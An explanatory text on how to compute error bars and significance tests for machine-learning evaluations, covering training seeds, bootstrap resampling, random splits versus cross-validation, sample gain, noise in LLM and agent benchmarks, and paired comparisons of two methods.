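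In the running example with ten borderline examples, B is about 0.1175 and τ² is zero. The standard error is √(0.1175/200), or 2.4 points. Five runs have thus reduced the standard error of a single run only from 2.5 to 2.4 points, and the "± 0.4" was too small by a factor of about six. A results section could state:

> Mean accuracy over five training runs was 85.0% on the 200 official test examples (standard deviation between runs 0.8 points; standard error 2.4 points). The standard error includes variation from the choice of test examples and seeds, but not from the choice of training examples.

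Readers who have only the published averages can use p(1 − p)/n + V/K, which is slightly too large. Here it gives 2.5 points.

Seeds matter more when the test set is large. With 20,000 test examples, a spread of 0.8 points between runs would almost entirely reflect real differences in accuracy, because independent errors could produce a spread of at most 0.25 points. The test examples would contribute 0.25 points to the standard error and the five runs 0.36, for a combined 0.44. More runs would reduce the standard error considerably.

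For metrics such as F1 that are not simple averages, a bootstrap can replace the formula. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained BERT from scratch 25 times and released all the models so that other researchers could study the effect of seeds without training their own. Their "Multi-Bootstrap" draws models and test examples separately, both with replacement, and averages the drawn models' scores on the drawn examples. With very few runs, it underestimates the variance due to differences between models, by about a fifth for five runs.

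Sellam and colleagues used it to compare two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, using text with swapped pronouns either throughout training or only in an extra stage at the end. Swapping pronouns throughout gave a lower bias score on a test covering 60 occupations. The difference changed sign in 0.5% of resamples when they resampled only the models, 5.3% when they resampled only the occupations, and 13.2% when they resampled both. Error bars from seeds alone would therefore have made fairly weak evidence look like a clear improvement.

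### Language models that give different answers

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. A researcher can measure this variation by repeating the whole test without retraining the model. Like the spread between seeds, the spread between these repeats doesn't show how much the score would change with different test questions.

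Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates "prediction noise", from different answers to one question, from "data noise", from the choice of questions. Let p be the model's chance of answering a particular question correctly. With N questions and K answers to each, the average score has variance

[ Var(p) + E[ p(1 − p) ] / K ] / N

where the variance and the average, E, run over the population of questions. Repeating the test reduces only the term with K. The spread between repeats gives an estimate of that term and contains no information about Var(p). It is the right error bar only if the claim is about those exact questions. Wang gives the example of a driving test with a published list of questions, and criticises the confidence intervals of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark with fewer than 100 command-line tasks, because they reflect only the noise between runs.

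The calculation is simpler than for training seeds. The model draws its answer to each question independently, so no run is systematically better than another, and τ² is zero. To get the standard error, the researcher can average the K results for each question, take the standard deviation of these averages and divide by √N.

Per-question results also give a much more precise estimate of the prediction noise than run scores do. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five answers to each, an estimate from the five run scores had about 500 times the variance of one from the individual questions. Estimating from individual questions doesn't work for training seeds, because one seed affects the answers to all the questions. It would also fail if something else changed for a whole run, such as the version of the model behind an API.

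Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. Lowering it may make repeated scores agree more closely, but it doesn't make a test with one answer per question (K = 1) more precise. If the average accuracy stays the same, prediction noise and data noise still add up to the same binomial variance, so reducing prediction noise increases data noise by the same amount. Wang saw this trade-off when comparing models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, while the total hardly changed.

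### Repeated runs of AI agents

Agents take many steps to complete a task, and their results vary especially visibly between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 agent configurations ten times each on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Across configurations, the gap between the best and worst of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation from 0.7 to 1.8 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model deterministic, did not reduce the spread.

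The rounding differences that make training runs vary also affect a model's answers, and one changed word can alter everything after it. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the agent's reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens (words or parts of words). Then a small difference in phrasing led the agent to search a single file in one run and a whole directory in the other. After the single-file search, it put its change in the wrong place and failed, while in the other run it succeeded.

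One of these agents solved 34.4% of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. Dividing by √10 gives a standard error of 0.5 points for the average of ten runs, but this leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. The binomial standard error for a single run on 500 tasks is 2.1 points. After subtracting the variance between runs, the choice of tasks contributes 1.5 points. The total standard error for ten runs is therefore about 1.6 points, three times the figure from the runs alone. The true standard error may be higher still, since the tasks come from only 12 software repositories.

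Variation differs between benchmarks. *WatchPoint* (2026), which tests agents on web development, compared two configurations that are identical until an agent's first attempt fails. At temperature zero, 11.5% of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail on that first attempt. If tasks change independently, the overall score has a standard deviation of only about 0.8 points, because most changes cancel out. Scores on single projects, with about 20 tasks each, vary much more, and one fell from 60% to 25%. In *AgentLens* (2026), the overall score of one coding agent also varied little over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a scale of 100, yet half of the 32 test scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others.

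Other agents are very consistent, which makes an error bar from repeated runs even more misleading. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), an agent that operates a computer attempted 50 tasks five times. In the standard setup it fully completed 42 tasks every time, two tasks four times, and six tasks never. The average success rate is 87.2%, and the spread between runs gives a standard error of at most 0.8 points. The formula based on each task's average gives 4.6 points, because another 50 tasks could easily have included three or four more that the agent can't do.

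Stable rankings need the same caution. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up computer programs, ran eight agents three times. Their scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points, but the same agents came first, second and last in every round. This is good evidence that random variation in the agents' behaviour did not decide those places. However, all three rounds used the same tasks, so the results don't show that the ranking would hold on different tasks.

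*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) repeats a single task unusually often, with 52 runs for each pairing of coding agent and model. That many runs can reveal rare failures and show in detail how results vary on that task. But variation between tasks can't be estimated from one task, so the data can't provide an error bar for performance on programming tasks in general.

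## How many splits, runs and resamples are enough

An error bar may come from 10,000 bootstrap resamples, five seeds or 20 random splits, and these counts aren't comparable. A resample takes a tiny fraction of a second and adds no data. A new seed or a new split requires another training run. A new split often requires another round of tuning too, but it tests the method on different examples.

### Bootstrap resamples

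For a given set of test results, unlimited resamples would give one exact bootstrap standard error. A finite number of resamples, B, gives the same value with some computational noise. If the resampled scores are roughly normal, the relative error of the standard error is about

1 / √(2B)

The random choice of resamples makes a bootstrap standard error vary by about 7% with 100 resamples, 2% with 1,000 and 0.7% with 10,000. In the running example, two researchers who each draw 100 resamples from the same 200 test results might get standard errors of 2.4 and 2.7 points. With 1,000 resamples, both would get about 2.5.

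The percentile interval needs more resamples, because a few extreme values determine its ends. For roughly normal scores, the noise in each end is about 2.7 standard errors divided by the square root of the number of resamples. In the example, this noise is 0.7 points with 100 resamples, 0.2 with 1,000 and less than 0.1 with 10,000. Rescoring saved results takes so little time that 10,000 is a sensible default.

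More resamples can't make up for a small sample, as Eve and colleagues found with their own error bars. They repeated an experiment on 1,000 simulated datasets, divided the results into groups of 50, and computed 95% intervals for each group from 1,000 resamples. Only 216 of the 240 intervals, or 90%, contained the value computed from all 1,000 datasets. A few extreme datasets contribute much of the variance, and a group of 50 rarely contains them, so resampling the group can't reveal them. Bias-corrected intervals, including BCa, did no better. With groups of 200, 56 of 60 intervals contained the value.

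### Seeds

Training runs take far more compute than resamples, so researchers usually have only a few, which give a poor estimate of the true spread in scores. If the scores of K runs are roughly normal, the relative error of their standard deviation is about 1/√(2(K − 1)). The last column of the table shows the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation when the observed one is 0.8 points.

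| Runs | Relative error of the standard deviation | t multiplier for a 95% interval | True standard deviation if the observed one is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 4.30 | 0.4 to 5.0 |
| 5 | 35% | 2.78 | 0.5 to 2.3 |
| 10 | 24% | 2.26 | 0.6 to 1.5 |
| 20 | 16% | 2.09 | 0.6 to 1.2 |

An interval based on the spread between runs uses the t multiplier instead of the usual "about two". This matters a great deal with three runs, because the average plus or minus two standard errors has only 82% coverage, even if the question is just how the method does on this test set. A multiplier of about two is fine when most of the standard error comes from the choice of test examples, as in the running example, because 200 test results estimate that part of the error well.

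The table assumes that scores are normally distributed, which is wrong for methods that occasionally fail to learn. If one run in 20 fails, five runs have a 77% chance of including no failures, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Failures were rarer in a simulation by Eve and colleagues, who tuned small neural networks by random search and trained 20 on each of 1,000 datasets. Of the 20,000 networks, 51 had a test error more than ten times the median. These came from only 45 of the datasets, so a researcher with just one dataset would probably have seen no failures.

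The number of seeds worth running on a fixed split depends on the size of the test set. More runs reduce the τ²/K part of the variance, which comes from real differences between the trained models. They don't reduce the B/n part, which comes from the choice of test examples (B here is a variance, not the number of resamples). It is sensible to stop when the two parts are equal, which takes about ten runs with 20,000 test examples and a spread of 0.8 points between runs. The standard error is then 0.36 points, compared with 0.44 for five runs and 0.31 for 20, and it never falls below 0.25 however many runs are added.

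With only 200 test examples, extra seeds add almost no precision. Three to five runs are still useful for checking whether training is stable. In the fixed-split simulations by Eve and colleagues, five runs of a small neural network reduced test-sampling noise nearly as much as 20 did.

### Random splits and the floor

For random resplits, the corrected variance (1/J + n₂/n₁) × S² gives the precision to expect from J splits. The table uses the ten-split example, with 800 training examples, 200 test examples and a standard deviation of 2.6 points between splits. It assumes this standard deviation stays the same as J grows.

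| Splits | Corrected standard error | t multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.74 points | 2.78 | ± 4.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.26 | ± 3.5 |
| 20 | 1.42 | 2.09 | ± 3.0 |
| 25 | 1.40 | 2.06 | ± 2.9 |
| 100 | 1.33 | 1.98 | ± 2.6 |
| Unlimited | 1.30 | 1.96 | ± 2.5 |

Going from five splits to ten narrows the interval by more than a quarter, mostly because the multiplier falls. Going from 25 to 100 takes four times as much computation and narrows the interval by about a tenth.

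More splits cannot reduce the standard error below a certain level, because they average out only the variation from how the 1,000 examples are divided, not the variation from which examples the researcher collected.

Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization*, derived the same pattern for large datasets while studying how to tune models. If α is the share of the data in each test part, the variance after M random splits is

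1 + (1 − α) / (Mα)

times the floor. With α = 0.2, this factor is 5 for one split, 1.8 for five, 1.4 for ten and 1.2 for 20. The square roots of the factors give exactly the ratios between the standard errors in the table. In the same theory, cross-validation reaches the floor after a single round, because it tests every example once. A researcher who can afford only five training runs should therefore use five-fold cross-validation instead of five random splits.

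Eve and colleagues compared the two schemes on PatchCamelyon, the lymph-node image dataset, using three neural networks and 240 training images. After five training runs, cross-validation had reduced the noise more for all three networks. After 20 runs (four rounds of cross-validation), neither scheme was consistently better. The uncertainty was large throughout.

Nadeau and Bengio used 15 splits in their simulations. In the running example, 15 splits would give a standard error of 1.46 points, about 13% above the floor. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues recommend at least 25 splits, which is also reasonable by this formula. With 25 splits, the standard error is within 8% of the floor and the relative error of S falls to about 14%.

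### Measuring the sample gain

The floor of 1.30 points depends on Nadeau and Bengio's approximation, under which retesting an example with another model adds no information. If different models make different mistakes, retesting does add information, and extra splits should remain useful for longer.

To find out how much longer, Eve and colleagues measured the sample gain, which is how many times larger a single test set would have to be to match the precision of several splits. Their procedure needs far more data than an ordinary benchmark has:

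1. Draw a dataset of ordinary size and make K random splits, each with 80% of the examples for training and 20% for testing.
2. Train a model on each split and measure its error on the test part.
3. Measure each model's true error almost exactly on a very large separate set (100,000 examples in the simulations).
4. Subtract each model's true error from its test error, and average the K differences.
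5. Repeat this with many fresh datasets and calculate the variance of the average difference.
6. Calculate the same variance for a single split, using test sets two, three, four and more times as large.
7. Find the size at which the single split is as precise as the K splits.

The sample gain from K splits is how many times larger the test set would have to be for a single split to have the same variance. If it would have to be 7.5 times as large, the gain is 7.5. When the noise variance is inversely proportional to the size of the test set, the gain is the single-split variance divided by the K-split variance.

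The next table shows results for simulated regression data with 1,000 training examples. Its first row gives the gain implied by Nadeau and Bengio's approximation. This gain can't exceed 5 when a fifth of the data is held out for testing.

| Method | 5 splits | 10 splits | 20 splits | 200 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied by the approximation | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Ridge regression | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
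| Large ensemble of decision trees | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Small neural network | 3.3 | 5.0 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| Ridge regression on random features | 3.6 | 6.6 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

The approximation is very accurate for ridge regression and the tree ensemble. It fails for the other two methods, whose gains after 200 splits are two to three times the predicted maximum.

Eve and colleagues measured gains in accuracy after 20 splits on real data. The gains were 7.6 to 11.1 for four image networks with 400 training images from PatchCamelyon, and 6.1 to 11.1 for three language models with 1,000 Yelp reviews. Each estimate is rough because it comes from only 50 datasets (the interval for the highest gain runs from 7.9 to 16.7), and estimates from so few datasets tend to be a little high. Still, all seven intervals lie above 4.2, the gain that the approximation implies.

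### Why some methods gain more

Suppose two splits test the same difficult example. A stable method produces nearly the same model twice, so both models probably get the example wrong, and the second result is redundant. With an unstable method, one model may get it right and the other wrong, so averaging the two results gives a better idea of how the method does on such examples.

Tuning can have the same effect, because it may choose different settings on different splits. When Eve and colleagues tuned the neural network on every split with a grid search, the gain after 20 splits rose from 6.8 to 14.2. Random search gave 31.5, but a few failed networks distorted this estimate, and a more robust calculation gave 16.1. For the tree ensemble, a grid search selected nearly the same settings every time and the gain hardly changed. Each search took 37 training runs per split, 36 to test 12 settings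 with three-fold cross-validation and one to train the final model.

The simulations in the table may exaggerate how common large gains are, because their data have no random noise in the answers. Noise makes all models miss the same examples by similar amounts, so their losses become more alike. A later set of simulations included noise and covered nine methods. Only 31 of the 243 combinations of method and data had a gain of at least 7 after 20 splits, and most of those used single decision trees, which are known to be unstable. The gains on PatchCamelyon and Yelp are therefore better evidence than the simulations that extra splits help neural networks.

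Gains are smaller when there is very little data. With five training examples, 20 splits gave gains of only 2.2 to 2.9. With so few examples, each one influences the models so much that training on it in one split and testing on it in another makes the two splits' results depend on each other.

### What the gain leaves out

The sample gain measures only the reduction in test-sampling noise. It leaves out all training variation, including the part that more splits of the same dataset can't average out. For example, if the 1,000 examples are unusually good for training, the models from all the splits will be better than the method's models usually are.

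Suppose that a single split has test-sampling noise of 2.5 points and that the training data shared across splits contributes another 1 point of error. A gain of 5 reduces the noise to 2.5/√5 = 1.12 points, for a total error of √(1.12² + 1²) = 1.5 points. A gain of 10 reduces the total only to 1.27 points. Doubling the gain reduces the test-sampling noise by 29%, but it reduces the total error in estimating the method's expected accuracy by only 15%.

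Researchers therefore shouldn't divide a single-split standard error by the square root of the gain and report the result as an error bar for the method. They should still report the corrected variance, although it is less accurate for unstable methods.

### Predicting the gain from the first few splits

Researchers can't measure the sample gain on an ordinary dataset, but they can estimate how much further splits are likely to help. Eve and colleagues propose a statistic called the redundancy, written w here, which requires no extra training or labels:

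1. Run three to five random splits and save the loss on every test example.
2. For each pair of splits, find the examples that were in both test parts.
3. Calculate the covariance between the two models' losses on these examples, and the variance of each model's losses.
4. Average the covariances over all pairs, and divide by the average variance. The result is the loss correlation.
5. Multiply it by the share of the data in each test part.

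In the running example, two test parts of 200 share about 40 examples. Suppose both models get 31 of these right and both get three wrong, while each model alone gets another three wrong. Each has an error rate of 6/40, or 0.15. The covariance is 3/40 − 0.15², or 0.0525, and the variance is 0.15 × 0.85, or 0.1275. The loss correlation is therefore 0.41, and multiplying by 0.2 gives a redundancy of 0.08. (A real calculation would average over several pairs, because 40 examples give a noisy result.)

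The multiplication by 0.2 is necessary because two test parts have only a fifth of their examples in common. If the dependence between splits comes only from these shared examples, w is the correlation between the test-sampling errors of two splits. Putting w in place of r in Nadeau and Bengio's formula for the variance of an average, and dividing the single-split variance by the result, gives

gain ≈ K / (1 + (K − 1)w)

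If two models always have the same loss on a shared example, their loss correlation is 1 and w is 0.2. This equals Nadeau and Bengio's approximation for r, so their approximation describes the most redundant case.

| Redundancy | 5 splits | 10 splits | 20 splits | 40 splits | 100 splits | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.15 | 3.1 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
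| 0.08 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 7.9 | 9.7 | 11.2 | 12.5 |
| 0.03 | 4.5 | 7.9 | 12.7 | 18.4 | 25.2 | 33 |

Eve and colleagues checked the formula on 663 simulated combinations of method and data. When they averaged over many datasets, the redundancy after three splits correlated strongly with the gain across combinations (rank correlation −0.81), and the typical gain was within a few percent of the formula's prediction. On PatchCamelyon, with four networks, three training sizes and three metrics, the rank correlation was −0.90. The median ratio of predicted to measured gain was 1.04, though individual ratios ranged from 0.38 to 1.29.

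The prediction is less reliable in practice because a researcher has only one dataset. A preregistered simulation tested it under these conditions by calculating the redundancy separately for each of 12,150 runs. The correlation between redundancy and the logarithm of the gain at 20 splits was −0.58 when redundancy was calculated after three splits, and −0.65 after five.

High redundancy is a good reason to stop adding splits, but low redundancy shows only that more may be worthwhile. Among the third of runs with the highest redundancy after three splits, only 2% belonged to combinations with a gain of 7 or more at 20 splits, and none to combinations with a gain of 10. Among the third with the lowest redundancy, 34% belonged to combinations with a gain of 7 or more.

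The formula also leaves out the effect of training on an example in one split and testing on it in another. This effect can't be estimated from a single dataset, and it seems to matter most when data are scarce. With 75 or fewer training examples, typical gains were about 20% smaller than the formula predicts.

The calculation needs several examples in both test parts, so Eve and colleagues consider it reliable only for datasets of more than about 20 labelled examples, with at least four or five in each test part. Below that size, all the methods they tested still gained from using more than five splits, so a researcher can add more splits without it. The redundancy also requires a separate loss for each example, which rules out AUC and, by the same reasoning, F1, although the sample gain exists for both. A researcher who reports AUC could calculate the redundancy from another loss, such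 as accuracy, but it would predict the gain for that loss and not necessarily for AUC.

### A stopping rule for a fixed budget

The formula leads to a simple target. With 2/w splits, the gain is about two thirds of its maximum. Doubling the number of splits from there raises the gain by only about 20% and reduces test-sampling noise by about 9%. The target is ten splits for a redundancy of 0.20, 25 for 0.08 and 67 for 0.03. A researcher with a fixed budget could proceed as follows:

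1. Work out how many splits the budget allows, including the tuning on each split.
2. If it allows only five, use one round of five-fold cross-validation and stop.
3. Otherwise, run five random splits with one new seed for each (several seeds per split would gain less precision for the same computing), and calculate the redundancy. If training is very expensive, three splits will do, but the reading is about half again as noisy.
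4. If the redundancy is above about 0.15 (with a fifth of the data for testing), stop at 10 to 15 splits.
5. If it is lower, continue to 2/w splits or to the end of the budget, whichever comes first.

These limits concern the precision of the average score. A paper that also reports a 95% interval should use 25 splits if it can, even when redundancy is high, because the interval also depends on S and the t multiplier. Beyond 25 splits, the average may still become more precise if redundancy is low, but the corrected interval will hardly get narrower.

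The researcher shouldn't use the average score to decide when to stop. Someone who keeps adding splits until the result looks good will tend to stop after a lucky split. Using the redundancy instead avoids most of this problem, since it depends on whether the models make the same mistakes and not directly on the average score.

### When more labelled data would help more

The sample gain lets a researcher compare extra training runs with extra labels. If the running example had the same gains as the simulations, 20 splits with ridge regression would be equivalent to enlarging a single test set from 200 examples to about 820, so 19 extra training runs would replace 620 labels. Another 180 splits would replace only 140 more. For ridge regression on random features, the same 180 splits would replace 1,240 labels. If the models take seconds to train and a doctor has to label every example, the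 extra 180 splits may be worthwhile even to save 140 labels. If each model takes a day to train and labels are cheap, collecting more labels becomes the better choice after far fewer splits.

New data also lower the floor on the standard error for a claim about the method's expected accuracy. In the running example, 25 splits give a corrected standard error of 1.40 points, and unlimited splits would reduce it by only 0.1 points. With 500 more labelled examples, the researcher could keep 800 for training and test on 700. If the method is stable, 25 splits would then give a standard error of about 1.1 points.

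For a claim about one trained model, only more test examples help, and their number has to quadruple to halve the standard error.

Labeling more examples is also better than adding splits when the dataset has too few of the examples that determine the score. If only ten of 1,000 examples are positive, the recall estimate from every split is based on some of the same ten. Extra splits are somewhat useful if the model is unstable, because its predictions for those ten may change with the training set, but no number of splits can show how the method performs on other kinds of positive case. Likewise, if a dataset's scans come from only eight patients, extra splits can't replace scans from new patients.

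## Comparing two methods

Researchers usually test both methods on the same examples. Both scores rise on an easy test set and fall on a hard one, so the difference between them tends to vary less than separate error bars suggest. Many papers still print an error bar for each method and leave readers to check whether the bars overlap, which is the wrong way to compare the methods.

Suppose that a second classifier, B, gets 160 of the 200 test examples in the running example right, while the first classifier, A, gets 170. The 95% interval is about 80–90% for A and 74–86% for B. The intervals overlap a lot, but that doesn't settle the matter. Even when two results are independent, 95% intervals of equal width only just touch when the p-value is about 0.006. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two classifiers were equally accurate. Researchers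 usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05.)

### Two models on the same test set

To compare the classifiers properly, the researcher needs to know which examples each one gets right.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 152 | 18 |
| A wrong | 8 | 22 |

The variance of a difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

Combining the two separate error bars leaves out the covariance and gives a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15/200 + 0.80 × 0.20/200), or 3.8 points. The interval for the 5-point difference is then −2.4 to 12.4 points.

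The paired calculation starts from the difference on each example, which is +1 for the 18 examples that only A gets right, −1 for the 8 that only B gets right, and 0 for the other 174. The standard error of the average difference is

SE = √( [ (18 + 8)/200 − 0.05² ] / 200 ) ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 points. The 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 9.95 points, so it barely excludes zero. To get the same precision without pairing, the researcher would need more than twice as many test examples.

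The exact form of McNemar's test uses the same table without a normal approximation. It excludes the 174 examples on which both classifiers are right or both are wrong. If the classifiers are equally accurate, each of the other 26 is as likely to favour A as B. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8, in either direction, is then 0.076, so the difference is not significant at the usual 0.05 level.

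Dietterich gives an approximate version of the test, which compares

( |18 − 8| − 1 )² / (18 + 8) ≈ 3.1

with a threshold of 3.84. The −1 is a correction for the fact that counts are whole numbers. Without it the result would be 3.846, just over the threshold.

The paired interval and the exact test therefore differ only in how they treat a borderline count. With 26 examples counted, the exact p-value can be 0.076 (18 to 8) or 0.029 (19 to 7), but nothing in between, so no cut-off gives a false-positive rate of exactly 5%. The rate is 7.6% if 18 to 8 counts as significant and 2.9% if significance requires at least 19 to 7.

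A single example can reverse either verdict. If B had missed one of the 8 examples that only B got right, the exact p-value would have been 0.043. If A had missed one of its 18, the normal interval would have included zero. The results give some evidence that A is more accurate, but not enough to be confident. A paper could report:

> A was 5.0 points more accurate than B on the 200 official test examples (95% interval 0.1 to 9.9, paired by example; exact McNemar test, p = 0.08).

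McNemar's test works only for right-or-wrong results. For F1, AUC and other metrics, the researcher can use a paired bootstrap, which resamples the test set as in the ordinary bootstrap but keeps the two models' results on each example together and records the difference between their metrics. Drawing separate resamples for A and B would lose the benefit of pairing. In the example, the paired bootstrap also gives a standard error of 2.5 points for the difference in accuracy, and its percentile interval runs from 0 to 10 points. If the test examples come in groups, the researcher should again resample whole groups. McNemar's test treats the examples as independent, so its p-value would probably be too small for such data.

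### From two models to two methods

These calculations compare two trained classifiers. A's method could still be no better than B's, because A might have come from a lucky training run. Suppose that the true accuracies of each method's models have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, as earlier, and that the two runs are independent. The standard error of the difference between the methods is then √(2.5² + 2 × 1.4²), or 3.2 points, and the p-value rises to about 0.12.

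One shortcoming of McNemar's test, according to Dietterich, is that it doesn't measure variation from the training data or from random choices in training, so a researcher should use it only if that variation is probably small. Another is that it compares methods trained on only part of the dataset, so Dietterich had to assume that the relative difference between two methods changes slowly as the training set grows.

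The ranking of two methods can change with the size of the training set. Eve and colleagues compared image networks on PatchCamelyon, a dataset of lymph-node images, and estimated their true accuracy from 244,912 other images. With 24 training images, DenseNet121 was 2.6 points more accurate on average than MobileNetV2. With 240, it was 0.9 points less accurate. A claim that one method is better than another should therefore state the training size.

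A researcher who has trained each method with several seeds on a fixed split can adapt the combined standard error for a single method to the comparison. The calculation uses the difference between the two methods' average results on each example, and adds τ²/K for each method.

### Dietterich's simulations

Dietterich compared five tests by how often they detected a difference between equally good methods. The first simulations were somewhat idealised. Dietterich then tried four of the tests with real learning algorithms on realistic data and also measured their power.

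| Test | False positives | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of two proportions (unpaired) | Too many in some simulations, acceptable with real algorithms | Low |
| McNemar's test | Few | Reasonable |
| t-test on random resplits, uncorrected | Far too many | Not measured |
| t-test on one round of cross-validation | Somewhat too many | Highest |
| 5×2 cv test | Acceptable | Slightly higher than McNemar's |

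Dietterich left the uncorrected t-test on random resplits out of the second round because it did so badly and took so much computing. He wrote in the paper's abstract that researchers should never use it or the unpaired test of two proportions.

Dietterich recommended McNemar's test for methods that a researcher can run only once, because it was the only one of the five tests that needs a single run and has an acceptable rate of false positives. He preferred the 5×2 cv test for methods that can run ten times, because it directly measures variation from the training set. The second recommendation is now less convincing, because the 5×2 cv test had little power in Nadeau and Bengio's simulations.

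### The corrected resampled t-test

Nadeau and Bengio repaired the test that Dietterich rejected by replacing its variance with the corrected variance. The researcher trains both methods on the same J splits, subtracts their scores on each split, and computes

t = d̄ / √( (1/J + n₂/n₁) × S² )

where d̄ is the average difference and S is the standard deviation of the differences, not of the scores. The result is significant if it is further from zero than the critical value of the t distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom.

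Take the ten splits of the earlier example, on which one method averaged 84.6%. Suppose that it beats a simpler method on the same splits by

2.0, 1.5, 0.5, 3.0, 2.5, −1.0, 3.5, 1.0, 0.0, 2.0

points. The average difference is 1.5 points and S is 1.4.

| | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the difference | 0.44 points | 0.82 points |
| t | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| p-value | 0.008 | 0.10 |
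| 95% interval | 0.5 to 2.5 | −0.4 to 3.4 |

The uncorrected test makes fairly weak evidence look strong. Under Nadeau and Bengio's approximation, two equally good methods would appear significantly different about 26% of the time with ten splits and about 70% with 100.

Pairing still helps a great deal here. The corrected standard error of the first method's average was 1.54 points, nearly twice that of the difference. To get the full benefit, Bouthillier and colleagues advise generating the splits and seeds in advance and using the same ones for both methods. Sharing a seed for the initial weights may have little effect when the two networks have different architectures, but it does no harm. Leaving the seeds unset randomises everything with less effort, but loses part of the pairing.

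### Whether new splits give the same verdict

Two researchers can run the same significance test on the same dataset and reach different conclusions because they drew different splits. Bouckaert and Frank (2004), in *Evaluating the replicability of significance tests for comparing learning algorithms*, argued that researchers should judge a test by its replicability as well as its false positives and power. They define a test as having low replicability if its outcome depends strongly on how the data is divided. They measured the replicability of several popular tests, using standard learning algorithms and benchmark datasets. Eve and colleagues credit them with showing that the number of repetitions behind each performance estimate changes how such tests behave.

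In the ten-split example, suppose that the average difference over all possible splits of the 1,000 examples is 1.5 points, with a standard deviation of 1.4. If many researchers each drew ten splits and ran the corrected test, about 30% would find a significant difference. Any two of them would reach different conclusions about 42% of the time, despite using the same data and methods.

With thousands of splits, the researchers' averages converge, so the uncorrected test would give nearly all of them the same answer. That answer could still be wrong, because the difference between the methods may come from the particular 1,000 examples and disappear in a new dataset.

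In another paper, on estimating replicability efficiently, Bouckaert experimented with various combinations of tests and ways of splitting the data. The results suggested that researchers should avoid sign tests, which count how often each method wins but ignore by how much, because their replicability is low.

Replication on new data is harder still. Berrar (2024) derived formulas for the probability that a significant result will replicate, for comparisons in cross-validation and across several datasets. A p-value just below 0.05 predicts replication barely better than a coin flip, because if the true difference equals the observed one, a repeat is about equally likely to fall on either side of the threshold. For a replication probability of about 95%, Berrar recommends a significance threshold of 0.003 or lower.

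### Winning most of the runs

With enough data, even a difference too small to matter becomes statistically significant. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore propose measuring how often A beats B when both run with the same split and seeds. They call this the probability of outperforming, P(A > B), and estimate it by the share of paired runs in which A performs better.

They suggest 75% as the target, but their rule doesn't simply require A to win 75% of the runs. The researcher bootstraps the pairs of runs to get a 95% interval for P(A > B), and concludes that A is better if

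- the lower end is above 50%, so that luck is an unlikely explanation, and
- the upper end is above 75%, so that the advantage may be large enough to matter.

With 29 runs, A needs only 20 wins, or 69%, to meet both conditions. In the ten-split example, the first method wins eight splits, ties one and loses one. The lower end of the interval is exactly 50%, so the rule is inconclusive, as is the corrected t-test.

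Bouthillier and colleagues tested the rule by simulating pairs of methods with the variances they had measured on their five deep-learning tasks. They compared it with two common practices that accept A if it is ahead by more than a threshold δ. One uses a single run of each method, and the other uses the average of 50 runs. They set δ to about two standard deviations of a single score, which matched the typical size of published improvements.

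| Criterion | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| One run of each method, difference above δ | about 10% | about 75% |
| Average of 50 runs, difference above δ | under 5% | about 90% |
| Probability of outperforming, 50 runs | about 5% | about 30% |

A false positive here means accepting A when it is no better than B, and a false negative means rejecting A when it truly wins at least 75% of runs. Tuning each method only once took far less computing and left the rule's rates of both errors about the same.

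The single-run criterion is clearly poor, but the comparison puts averages at a disadvantage. If the two methods' scores are independent and equally variable, A wins 75% of runs when its true advantage is about one standard deviation, and about 92% when its advantage reaches the threshold of two. The average criterion therefore misses most of the improvements that the simulation counts as real, however precisely the researcher measures them. Bouthillier and colleagues attribute this to the threshold, and note that a t-test differs from the average criterion only in adjusting its threshold to the variance and the number of runs. The results are a good argument against fixed thresholds, but not against comparing averages.

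Their own rule also has a threshold, and the choice of that threshold is its weak point. They chose 75% because it separated noise from published improvements in their five tasks, and they say that the research community should set the standard. But P(A > B) depends on the benchmark as well as the methods. If A is truly 1 point better and the differences between paired runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, A wins about 69% of runs, which is below the threshold. With test sets four times as large, the standard deviation could fall to 1 point, and the same improvement would then pass the threshold because A would win about 84% of runs.

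The threshold also determines how many runs the researcher needs. For a 5% rate of both false positives and false negatives, Bouthillier and colleagues use

N ≥ [ (1.645 + 1.645) / ( √6 × (γ − 0.5) ) ]²

where γ is the threshold. This gives 29 runs of each method for 75%, 181 for 60% and 722 for 55%. The formula comes from a test that compares every score of A with every score of B. Counting wins within pairs uses less information, so 29 runs are not quite enough. A method that truly wins 75% of the time has only an 83% chance of winning at least 20 of them.

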